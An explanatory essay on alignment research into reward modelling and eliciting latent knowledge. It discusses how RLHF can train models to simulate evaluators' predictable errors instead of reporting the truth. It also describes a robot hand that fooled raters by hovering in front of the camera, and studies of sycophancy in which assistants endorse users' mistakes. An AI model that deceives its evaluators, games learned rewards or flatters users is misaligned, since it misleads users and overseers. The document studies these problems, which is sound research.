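# Inferring what a human means in reward modelling and eliciting latent knowledge

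## How models are trained on human judgements

Reward modelling and eliciting latent knowledge are two areas of research in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people want. Both deal with properties that people care about but cannot write down as a formula, such as whether an answer is correct or whether a robot has finished its job. Developers therefore collect human judgements about examples and train a model on those. Reward modelling tries to produce a function that scores behaviour by how well it meets the human's aim, so that another model can learn to score highly. Eliciting latent knowledge tries to get a model to answer honestly about what it has inferred of the world, including things its trainers cannot see. The data in both areas record what people said about each example, which is sometimes wrong.

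In 2017, the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind were training simulated robots and game-playing programs by showing human evaluators pairs of short video clips and asking which clip was better. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. Clips that looked like a grasp won their comparisons, and training strengthened whatever movements had produced them, so the behaviour could arise without any intent to deceive. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could estimate depth. The repair was easy because someone had noticed the mistake and could tell which cue the evaluators were missing.

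### Learning from labels

The basic technique is supervised learning. A developer collects examples, labels each one with the output the model should produce, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels. A number called the loss measures the mismatch between outputs and labels. Training makes many small changes to the parameters, most of which lower the loss slightly. If a label is wrong, giving the correct output instead does not lower the loss.

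A model generalises when it also does well on examples outside its training set. This is the purpose of training, since people have already labelled the training examples. Generalisation is easiest when the new cases resemble the old ones. Distribution shift occurs when they differ systematically, as when a spam filter trained on last year's mail is used on this year's, in which spammers use new tricks. A low loss on the training set is then weak evidence of how the model will behave.

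### From comparisons to a policy

Supervised learning alone helps little when people cannot supply the right output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper that the OpenAI post announced, gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. A person can recognise a good attempt without being able to write a rule for it. If the robot has many joints and an unfamiliar body, the person may not be able to demonstrate the task either.

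The usual tool for such tasks is reinforcement learning, in which a model called the policy tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and changes to get more reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. The thermostat begins by switching the heater on and off at random and ends up heating the room when it is cold. Its reward can be written in one line, but nobody has such a short rule for scoring how well an egg is scrambled. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the written reward with a learned one.

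In the 2017 version, the policy acts, at first randomly, and the system cuts clips of one to two seconds from the recording. An evaluator sees two clips side by side and picks the better one, marks a tie, or answers "can't tell". A tie counts half for each clip, and "can't tell" pairs are left out of the data. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because they found that people gave comparisons more consistently. Contractors needed three to five seconds for a typical pair. Their written instructions were to judge only by events they saw in the clip.

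Next comes the reward model, a neural network that takes in an output and returns a score. Nobody has told it what the scores should be; it has only the choices. The link between the two is a formula that goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It assumes that every output has some underlying score r, and that an evaluator's choice is a noisy reading of the difference between two scores:

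P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives clip A a score of 2 and clip B a score of 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 1 / 1.37 ≈ 0.73, so evaluators are predicted to choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Lambert points out that only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give about 73%. Chess ratings use the same principle to predict the chance that one player beats another from the difference in their points.

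The loss for a single comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the evaluator's choice. In the example it is 0.31 if the evaluator picks A and 1.31 if the evaluator picks B, so a surprising choice changes the parameters more than an expected one. For a pair that many evaluators have seen, the loss is lowest when the predicted rate equals the observed rate. If 73 people in 100 choose A, the best gap is about 1. The gap measures how reliably people choose A, not how much better A is. A can be chosen 73% of the time because it is slightly better in a way that is easy to see, or because it is much better in a way that is hard to see.

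Christiano and colleagues adjusted for human error by assuming a 10% chance that an evaluator answers at random, because people sometimes slip even in obvious cases. The predicted probability therefore never rises above 95%, and a gap of 1 gives about 71%. This accounts for occasional lapses of attention, but not for an error that every evaluator makes every time. If they all mistake a hovering hand for a grasping one, the data will contain a strong, consistent preference for hovering over an obvious miss, and the reward model will fit that preference like any other.

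The last step is ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's scores in place of a written reward. The steps run at the same time, so people keep comparing new behaviour as the program learns. The method took little human time. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as those trained by reinforcement learning on the tasks' true rewards, and a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour. Results on Atari video games were more mixed. In Qbert, the program never learned to beat the first level from human feedback. The researchers thought this might be because short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

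They also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced a program that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and that kept the same rally going indefinitely. According to DeepMind's companion post, *Learning through human feedback*, the policy continues exploring after feedback stops, so the reward model has to extrapolate to situations on which it has had no feedback. Where it overestimates the reward, the policy learns the wrong behaviour. This distribution shift is unusual because the policy causes it by improving against the reward model.

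The failures in the Pong rally and the robot hand call for different remedies. In Pong the evaluators judged correctly, but the reward model had too few of their judgements, and more comparisons during training fixed the problem. The evaluators misjudged what the robot hand was doing, so more comparisons from the same camera angle would have reinforced the same behaviour.

### The same steps with language models

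Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, an OpenAI model that continues text, and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which the researchers used, with about 13,000 prompts, to train GPT-3 by supervised learning. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers for each of a further 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The reward model was a language model with its last layer replaced by one that returns a single number. A final round of reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

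That final round maximised the reward model's score minus a penalty:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, and the KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the model it started as. A larger β keeps the policy closer to that starting model. The penalty is there because, as the Pong rally illustrates, a reward model only approximates human opinion, and a policy that drifts far enough will find outputs on which the reward model is wrong.

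The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models correctly predicted about 72% of the choices made by the contractors who had trained them and about 70% of those made by other contractors, so what the models learned carried over from one group of people to another. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the method aligns a model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and made no claim about human values in general.

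RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert describes current practice as a mix of supervised learning on example conversations, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last of these, the reward comes from checking the result, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. Human judgement matters most for tasks whose results can't be checked this way.

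### Latent variables and Bayes nets

A latent variable is a quantity in a model of the world that we have to infer because nobody observes it directly. One example is the score r in the Bradley-Terry formula, which Christiano and colleagues treat as a hidden factor that explains the evaluators' choices. Another is the distance between the robot's hand and the camera. A flat image does not directly show this distance, so a viewer has to infer it from size, shadow and overlap, and may get it wrong.

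A Bayes net is a diagram of how variables depend on one another. Each variable is a node, arrows run to it from the nodes it depends on, and it has probabilities for its values given the values of those nodes. To reason with the net, one fixes the observed nodes and computes the probabilities of the rest. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use Bayes nets as a simplified picture of how both an AI model and a human might reason about a scene, though they acknowledge that real models are messier.

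The robot hand example can be drawn as three nodes in a row: what the hand is doing → what the camera shows → what the evaluator says. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hand grasps the object in 20% of early clips, hovers in front of it in 10% and misses in 70%, and that grasping and hovering produce the same picture. Of every 30 clips with that picture, 20 show a real grasp, so the probability of a grasp given the picture is two thirds. If training then raises hovering to 60% of clips while real grasps stay at 20%, only 20 of every 80 clips with that picture show a real grasp, and the probability falls to a quarter. An evaluator who always answers "grasped" on seeing the picture goes from being right two thirds of the time to being right a quarter of the time. The white lines that OpenAI added changed the arrow from hand to picture. Once hovering and grasping look different, an evaluator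 can tell from the picture whether the hand has grasped the object.

### Fact, evidence and judgement

The three nodes correspond to three things that are easy to confuse. The fact is what is true in the world, such as whether the hand is holding the object. The evidence is what the evaluator sees, here a clip from one camera. The judgement is what the evaluator says after seeing the evidence. When developers want a model to track a property such as "the hand is holding the object", that property, the intended concept, concerns the fact, but they have only evidence and judgements to train on.

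The evidence people judge can leave out a relevant fact. The standard versions of the 2017 robot tasks penalise large torques, meaning strong twisting forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because torque does not show on video, so a reward that included it would poorly match the preferences of people watching the clips. That was sensible in an experiment about preferences, but a developer who cared about torque could not have conveyed this through clips.

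A judgement can also be wrong when the evaluator has all the evidence. An evaluator can read every word of a chatbot's answer and still not know whether it is true. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) lists several reasons why people give wrong answers, including bias, lack of specialist knowledge, and questions that need more reasoning than a person can do in the time available. In one of its examples, deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice may require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law.

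The contractors who judged InstructGPT's outputs had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess from the text what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this guess could differ from the user's intention. They also tried to measure honesty, or whether the model's statements match its beliefs, but had no way to read those beliefs, so they instead measured truthfulness, or whether the statements are true.

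Eliciting latent knowledge tries to recover facts that human judges cannot see for themselves. It starts from the idea that a model may have to infer such facts to predict the evidence. Christiano, Cotra and Xu argue that if a model correctly predicts what a camera will show after a thief has tampered with it, the model must represent the tampering internally, even though no one could detect it by watching the video.

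## Why training data cannot tell the concept from the judgement

A model that has detected a thief tampering with a camera can answer questions about the scene in at least two ways. It can report the tampering, or it can report what a person watching the video would conclude. Both fit the training data equally well if the people who labelled it were always right, but the second fits better if they were sometimes wrong.

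Suppose an engineer reads short pieces of computer code and labels each one correct or incorrect. The intended concept, Y, is whether the code works. The evidence, O, is what the engineer can take in by reading it, and the judgement, J, is the label. A model trained on these labels might become the intended model, which outputs its best guess of Y, or a human simulator, which outputs its best guess of J and so answers as the evaluator would. The loss compares the model's output only with J.

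| Code | Truth (Y) | Engineer's label (J) | Intended model | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Has an obvious bug | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Has a subtle bug | incorrect | correct | incorrect | correct |

The intended model and the human simulator disagree only about code with a subtle bug. If the training set contains no such code, they have the same loss, so which one training produces must depend on something other than the data. If the training set does contain such code, with the engineer's mistaken label attached, the human simulator has the lower loss. Correcting the label makes J equal to Y in that row, but the data still doesn't favour the intended model, because a simulator of the better-informed evaluator gives the same answer.

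More labels from the same engineer do not help either. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. The engineer's labels identify J, but they identify Y only if we add an assumption about how the engineer's judgements depend on the truth.

A developer can try to keep errors out of the training data by using only questions that people answer reliably. At best, a model that reports the truth then fits the data as well as a model that predicts what a person would say. With free-text answers, the model of the person may fit slightly better even when every answer is true. A true answer can be worded in many ways, and predicting the wording that a particular person chose takes some understanding of how that person thinks.

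### An illustration in bits

A few labelling errors can matter a lot. Suppose the engineer has labelled 10,000 pieces of code and got 100 of them wrong, always by overlooking the same mistake in the same kind of loop. One standard way to compare explanations of a data set is to count the bits needed to write down each explanation, plus the bits needed to write down the data given that explanation. A longer explanation is better by this measure if it saves more bits on the data than its extra length adds.

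The intended model gives the right answer every time, so anyone using it to reconstruct the labels must also be told where the engineer went wrong. If the intended model treats errors as random events with a 1% chance, each correct label costs log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.0145 bits and each wrong one costs log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 6.64 bits. The average is

0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.0808 bits per label

which comes to about 808 bits for 10,000 labels. The human simulator contains the rule about loops, so it predicts every label at almost no cost. It has the smaller total unless its own description is more than 808 bits longer than the intended model's. That is 101 bytes, roughly one typed sentence.

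At a given error rate, the simulator's advantage grows with the number of labels, because the rule about loops has to be written down only once. With 100,000 labels and the same error rate, the advantage is about 8,080 bits. More careful labelling shrinks it. With 10,000 labels, the advantage would be 2,864 bits at an error rate of 5% and 114 bits at 0.1%.

This argument depends on the errors being predictable. If the 100 errors fell at random, the simulator could not predict them either, and both models would need 808 bits to encode the labels. In an intermediate case, all the errors fall among 200 recognisable pieces of code, and the engineer mislabels half of them. The simulator then needs one bit for each of those 200 labels and still saves about 608 bits.

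Training a neural network does not literally minimise a count of bits, and nobody knows how long either description would be in a network's parameters. The calculation shows how much extra complexity each avoided error justifies, which is not enough to predict what a given training run will produce. A real network might also learn neither model, and instead learn a collection of shortcuts that agree with the labels for other reasons.

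### The argument as a set of theorems

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the argument formally with causal influence diagrams. These are Bayes nets with added nodes for an agent's decisions and for the utility, which here is the reward given in training. An arrow from another node into a decision node means that the agent knows that node's value when it decides.

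Their running example is an AI system that reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and the developers see the same reports. Sunshine affects all three measurements, but nobody measures it. The diagram therefore has arrows from sunshine to the measurements and none from sunshine to the reward. The developers can check an answer about temperature against the report, but they have nothing to check an answer about sunshine against.

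Friedl and colleagues use "latent" to describe variables that are latent for the people asking the questions, though not necessarily for the AI system. The system may know more than they do because it has extra sensors or makes better use of the same ones. In one of the paper's examples, a drone streams data from its camera and laser range-finder to a human operator. The operator receives all the range-finder's data but cannot interpret them, while the drone's AI system can use them to work out the shapes of nearby objects.

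In the diagram, a distribution shift is a change to the probabilities at one or more nodes. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". An agent that knows about the jam and is rewarded for being right about the actual wind should stop repeating the gauge's reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it follows the best available policy under every possible shift.

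They then separate honesty from truthfulness by using two diagrams, one for how the environment really works and one for the agent's own model of it. An answer y to a question about Y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if y is the value that the agent's own model makes most probable:

P_agent(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P_agent(Y = y′ | what the agent observes), for every other value y′

A football referee who trusts linesmen with a 99% record and repeats one of their rare mistakes is honest but not truthful. The same is true of a referee who overrules a correct call because they wrongly believe the linesmen have taken bribes. The first referee lacked information, while the second had it but misused it.

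Theorem 4.1 shows that if the agent's observations determine the value of Y, and the agent is capable enough, its best guess is always correct, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. The proof uses an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent performing nearly optimally under a wide range of shifts must have a nearly correct causal model of its environment. The closer the agent comes to optimal performance, the smaller the error in its probabilities. Once that error is below one half, the agent gives the true value of Y a probability above one half, so that value is its best guess.

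The condition on observations is demanding because they must leave no doubt about Y. But Friedl and colleagues point out that rewarding truth also encourages honesty when some doubt remains. If a referee earns a bonus for every call that an infallible video review confirms, the referee does best by giving an honest best guess, even if it is sometimes wrong. Correct feedback can therefore make honesty the best policy in the cases it covers. The remaining theorems concern incorrect feedback and cases that feedback does not cover.

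Lemma 1 applies to goals in general. Suppose two goals recommend the same behaviour in all the training conditions, but in some new condition pursuing one of them does very badly by the standard of the other. If a training strategy could produce any agent that performs optimally in training, it could then produce one with the wrong goal. That agent would still act competently in the new condition, but in pursuit of the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

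Studying the agent's past behaviour may not reveal which goal it has. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what behavioural data alone can reveal about an agent's actions in new environments, assuming that a model of the world guides the agent. According to Friedl and colleagues, these bounds cover only goals that stay statistically correlated with the intended one after the shift to a new environment. A human simulator's goal might not stay correlated with it.

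Theorem 5.1 states that if evaluators make learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and behaves as an "evaluation simulator", which is the human simulator with any evaluation process in place of the human. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable answer differs from the most probable truth. The proof is that reward is highest when the agent's answer matches the evaluator's, so an optimal agent matches the evaluator even when it knows that the evaluator is wrong.

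Theorem 5.2 is the impossibility result of the title. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. "Give the most probable answer" and "give the evaluator's answer" require the same behaviour during training but different behaviour outside it, so Lemma 1 applies. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

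Friedl and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, no strategy is guaranteed to produce an honest agent. The word "may" in that result doesn't specify a probability, so the theorem allows for a strategy that produces an honest agent 999 times in 1,000, or only once. Theorem 5.1 is much stronger because it covers every optimal agent, but it requires the evaluator to make learnable mistakes in the training data.

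### How far the assumptions hold

Theorem 5.2 relies mainly on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. The proof shows that the simulator is an optimal agent, so a strategy that may output any optimal agent may output the simulator. Their abstract describes the result as covering any feedback-based strategy that "depends only on agent behaviour". That is broader than the theorem, because a strategy that scores only behaviour can still favour some agents over others. The network's design, its starting parameters and the order of the examples all influence which of several equally good solutions training finds. If developers knew that these influences favoured honesty, the theorem would no longer apply to them. They do not know this at present, so indifference fairly describes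 their position, though perhaps not the training process itself.

Theorem 5.1 assumes optimal agents, and real models are not optimal. In the example of the 10,000 labels, an honest model would agree with the engineer 9,900 times and a simulator would agree every time, so training that stops at 99% agreement could produce either. Optimal agents also face no penalty for complexity, so the theorem leaves out the trade-off measured in bits. The theorem comes closest to describing a large model after long training on many labels, because such a model has the capacity to learn the pattern of errors and training pushes it to use that pattern.

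The results that rest on Richens and Everitt's theorem also depend on its conditions. One condition is that the agent's answer doesn't affect anything in the environment that in turn affects its reward. An assistant violates this condition if its advice changes what people do next and, as a result, the ratings it receives. Friedl and colleagues cite later work that partly extends the theorem to such cases.

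Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model of the world contains the same variables as the real environment, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. This excludes ontology mismatch, in which a model represents the world in concepts that differ from ours. Dropping the assumption would probably make things worse for the intended model. A model can predict J whatever concepts it uses, because J is something a person says. But Y may correspond to nothing in the model's representation of the world, and then it is unclear what an honest answer would be. In the theorems, they also assume that the evaluator has a correct model of the world, which they call overly optimistic. These two assumptions make the formal problem easier than the real one, though its treatment of optimality makes it harder.

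### Intended and instrumental policies

Paul Christiano set out the informal argument in 2021. He imagined training an AI system to do a task, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. The training would use only questions that people could answer reliably. He hoped it would produce what he called the intended policy, which answers honestly to the best of its ability. The alternative was an instrumental policy, which gives good answers only because they lead to a low loss, and gives bad ones when good answers no longer do. The main example is a policy that predicts what a human would say.

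Christiano gave two reasons why training might produce the instrumental policy. The first is that predictable errors in the data would give that policy the lower loss, as with the overlooked loops. The second applies even to perfect data. If the system's main task already requires it to predict people, it can reuse that machinery to answer questions, whereas honest answers may require new machinery to translate the system's own picture of the world into human language. In terms of the earlier example, the simulator's description might then be shorter even before counting any errors.

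The opposite view is that "say what you know" is the simpler rule. The system must already have a picture of the world to do its task, and a single way of reading answers off that picture would cover every question. Christiano reported that many machine-learning researchers who were optimistic about alignment expected sufficiently capable models to generalise this way. He thought this optimism made it worth looking for cases where the intended generalisation was hard to get.

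### The dispute over biased ratings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, made a stronger claim in a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". He argued that the best predictive explanation of their ratings therefore includes the errors, and that a system that perfectly learned and maximised what the raters reward would kill them. Errors are "compactly describable" when a rule describing them takes few bits to state. The claim that the system would kill the raters needs much more support.

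Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), argue over that further step. Tyre accepts that a reward model trained on ratings will be wrong in places but doubts that this is catastrophic. He argues that if the model is a little off in a predictable direction, people lose some value in those places. Wentworth answers that a small error everywhere would be tolerable, but that human ratings are wildly wrong in some regions, and a powerful optimiser will steer towards those regions. As everyday evidence that people judge even their own happiness badly, he says they overestimate how long a bereavement or a crippling injury will make them unhappy and underestimate the effect of a long commute.

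Tyre then suggests that enough data might solve the problem. A model trained on a trillion varied examples of happy situations might learn a concept that is vague at the edges but right in every respect that matters. Wentworth agrees that the model would probably learn something close to the human concept of happiness, but doubts that the model would aim for it. Wherever happiness and high ratings differ in training, aiming for high ratings earns more reward. So a system can have the intended concept and use it in its reasoning while the feedback trains it to pursue something else.

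Tyre replies that early in training a system has no detailed model of the people who rate it, so it may first pick up simple concerns, such as not hurting anyone, and some of these might last. Wentworth expects a generally intelligent system to rely mostly on explicit models and search, which would leave less room for such early habits. Tyre is unconvinced, and cites GPT-4 as a fairly general system that he guesses is closer to a pile of overlapping rules of thumb. The dialogue does not settle this empirical question about how training unfolds.

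Tyre and Wentworth do agree that raters who know everything would remove the pressure towards ratings, because happy people and ratings that indicate happy people would always go together in training. Wentworth adds that training would still not determine which of the two the system came to want, and that other factors, such as which is simpler, would decide. Theorem 5.2 later formalised this tie. He also notes that Yudkowsky's claim describes what happens if a system optimises hard for ratings, but does not establish that a system trained on labelled examples would do so.

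In the discussion beneath his essay *The Pointers Problem* (2021), Abram Demski traces these difficulties to a general mistake by designers, who identify the process that generates feedback "too literally" with the truth it is meant to teach. He argues that any method that evaluates only outputs cannot distinguish a model that has learned the desired concept from one that has learned to model the feedback. It also cannot discourage the second, which scores very well on the feedback. In the essay, he proposes that no feedback should count as a gold standard and that people should also give feedback on how a system reasons. He concedes that the intended interpretation of the data will usually predict the data slightly less well than a model of how the feedback arises, so something must make up the difference.

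### Whether trained models represent the feedback at all

All of this may overstate how much a model learns about the feedback process. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues against the idea that a system trained by reinforcement learning will come to value reward for its own sake. In his account, reward strengthens the computations in the network that led to it. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active at that moment concern rubbish and bins, so those grow stronger. The robot does not need to represent the button or the person pressing it.

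Turner also answers the argument that training must favour reward-seekers because it selects for high reward. He replies that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects as strongly as it selects for getting reward. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures whose aim is genetic fitness.

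Applied to the engineer's labels, the objection is that a model may learn what working code looks like without learning anything about the engineer. If the labels contain no errors, this is consistent with the argument from the data, because it adds more candidates that fit the labels equally well. But if the labels contain errors that a model can learn, working code and a "correct" label no longer always go together, so selecting for one no longer selects equally strongly for the other.

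Turner's point does bear on what the model learns in that case. A network can reproduce the engineer's mistakes by learning "loops of this kind are fine", with no representation of the engineer. It would have the same training loss as a human simulator, so the training labels do not separate these two models either, but they would behave differently on new code. The simulator would make every mistake the engineer would make there, while the network that learned one false rule about loops would repeat that mistake and might get everything else right. The objection is therefore stronger against predictions that a system will seize control of its own ratings than against the claim that models absorb their evaluators' predictable errors.

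It also applies more naturally to a policy than to a reward model, because a reward model's output is designed to estimate J, whatever the model represents internally.

Critics have questioned how much of reinforcement learning Turner's argument covers. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on a forum, reports the pseudonymous writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited his essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a learned model of the world. Those methods include PPO, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, so his argument still covers an important class of systems.

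Another reply is that language models start reinforcement learning with relevant prior knowledge. Turner's robot has no concept of buttons or raters when it first encounters its reward button, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about people, their mistakes and how developers train AI systems. It may therefore already produce thoughts about what an evaluator wants to hear, and reward can strengthen them. In 2022 Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed this case. He has since accepted that it makes reward-seeking more likely than he had thought, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning alone will not produce a system that mainly pursues reward.

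*What Values May an AI Learn?*, an introductory essay on alignment, describes how such a preference might form in a simplified chatbot. A component called the critic learns to predict human ratings from the chatbot's internal reasoning. The critic could learn to mark down replies that differ from what the chatbot believes, which would amount to valuing honesty. But the chatbot also predicts how users will respond, so it already has an estimate of what the user believes. Marking down replies that differ from the user's beliefs is about as simple, and it predicts ratings better because users cannot penalise a falsehood they accept. Each undetected falsehood that earns a good rating also weakens any preference for honesty the critic has.

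That analysis assumes a critic trained from scratch. The essay acknowledges that current language models have no separate critic and begin by imitating human text, which probably helps explain why they mostly behave well. It is uncertain how long that influence lasts as developers add more reinforcement learning. Theory alone does not settle how often real models copy their evaluators' errors, so the evidence from reward models and deployed systems has to be considered separately.

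### What each kind of fix changes

The argument relies on four features of ordinary training, and each family of proposed fixes removes one of them. Ordinary training scores a model by its agreement with J. Methods that treat judgements as evidence instead model how J arises from Y and O, including how errors arise, so they can treat a label as a probable mistake. In the engineer's case, such a method would try to infer from the labels and other information that the engineer overlooks one kind of loop. It needs assumptions about how people err, because the labels alone do not provide them.

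Methods that improve the judge keep J as the target and try to bring it closer to Y. An engineer with better tools, more time or help from another AI system catches more of the subtle bugs, so the intended model and the simulator differ in fewer cases. The argument still applies to whatever the improved judge gets wrong.

Other methods keep the same judgements but drop the assumption that training favours neither of two models that fit them equally well. They add a penalty or change the training procedure to favour the intended model over the human simulator. Any reliable bias towards the intended model would be enough if the labels had no errors, but if they had learnable errors, the bias would have to outweigh the simulator's better fit, which was worth 808 bits in the example.

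Methods that read a model's internals can use information that its outputs don't show. The intended model and the simulator can give identical answers to every training question, even though the intended model computes them from its estimate of whether the code works, while the simulator uses its estimate of what the engineer will write. If researchers could locate the estimate of whether the code works inside the network, they could read it directly or use it to judge whether the model's answers are honest.

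## What reward models learn from human feedback

A reward model learns to predict evaluators' choices, so it gives higher scores to answers with features that evaluators tend to choose. Correctness is usually one of these features. Length is another, because longer answers often contain more. A reward model that adds points for length predicts evaluators' choices better than one that ignores it, but it also rewards padding. Training a policy on the scores makes this problem worse, because the policy moves towards high-scoring answers, including those that score well without matching the intended concept.

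### Cues that predict approval

*BiasReducer* (2026), which proposes a correction for reward models, lists several such cues, including length, agreement with the user, and confident wording that does not reflect correctness. These cues are hard to remove because each carries some real information about quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites two methods that weakened the link between length and score. Both made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. The paper also argues that correcting for one cue pushes the policy towards others. After a length correction, the most likely substitutes are confidence and agreement with the user.

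Some of the errors come from the reward models, not the evaluators. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the choices of reward models and people on pairs of answers in which the researchers had altered one answer to exaggerate a single cue. The reward models chose answers full of jargon or vague claims much more often than people did. The gap was smallest, about 15%, for heavily structured answers.

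### Sycophancy

Researchers have studied agreement with the user more than most other cues. They call it sycophancy when a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by flattering users or endorsing their mistakes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all since replaced. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. The assistants also went along with users who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, even though the assistants named the right one when asked.

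To see whether human feedback encourages this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train reward models. GPT-4 described each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a simple formula to the human choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if neither does. Each α is the weight that best fits the choices. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score replaced by a weighted sum of named features. The fitted formula predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature moved the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most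 predictive features, but truthful answers also won more often.

Evaluators might choose agreeable answers because they enjoy agreement, or because they cannot tell that the answers are wrong. A further experiment, on 266 common misconceptions, helps separate these explanations. Crowd-workers without internet access compared a reply that endorsed someone else's misconception with one that corrected it and explained why. Since the misconception was not their own, the endorsement did not flatter them. They usually chose the correction, but did so less often when the misconception was harder. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers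 had picked each endorsement from 4,096 attempts for its high score under another reward model.

Sycophancy also has sources other than feedback. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, saved at different stages of training. Models trained only to continue text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every model with further training did. That further training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from human preferences, so the result does not show that the reward model is the cause.

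Reward models have become less sycophantic. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five by adding a correct or incorrect suggestion to the user's message. All five still leaned towards the user's suggestion, though the four newer ones did much better than the older one. Exact comparisons between studies are risky because they measure sycophancy in different ways. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found five methods in the literature, and no study that checked whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

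### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

A 6-point lean in human choices sounds harmless, but training can turn it into a strong habit. If reinforcement learning fully maximises the score r minus β times the KL penalty, the resulting policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to

(starting probability of y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose evaluators choose the agreeable answer 56% of the time when all else is equal. The reward model then learns a score gap of about 0.24. If the starting policy agrees with the user half the time and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^2.4 ≈ 11, and the policy ends up agreeing about 92% of the time.

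Real answers differ in many ways at once, so agreement may rise or fall. According to the summary of *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the direction depends on whether the starting policy's agreeable answers tend to score higher than its other answers. Sharma and colleagues saw both. Picking the best of up to 32 answers with the Claude 2 reward model made two kinds of sycophancy rarer, but during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to flatter work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes.

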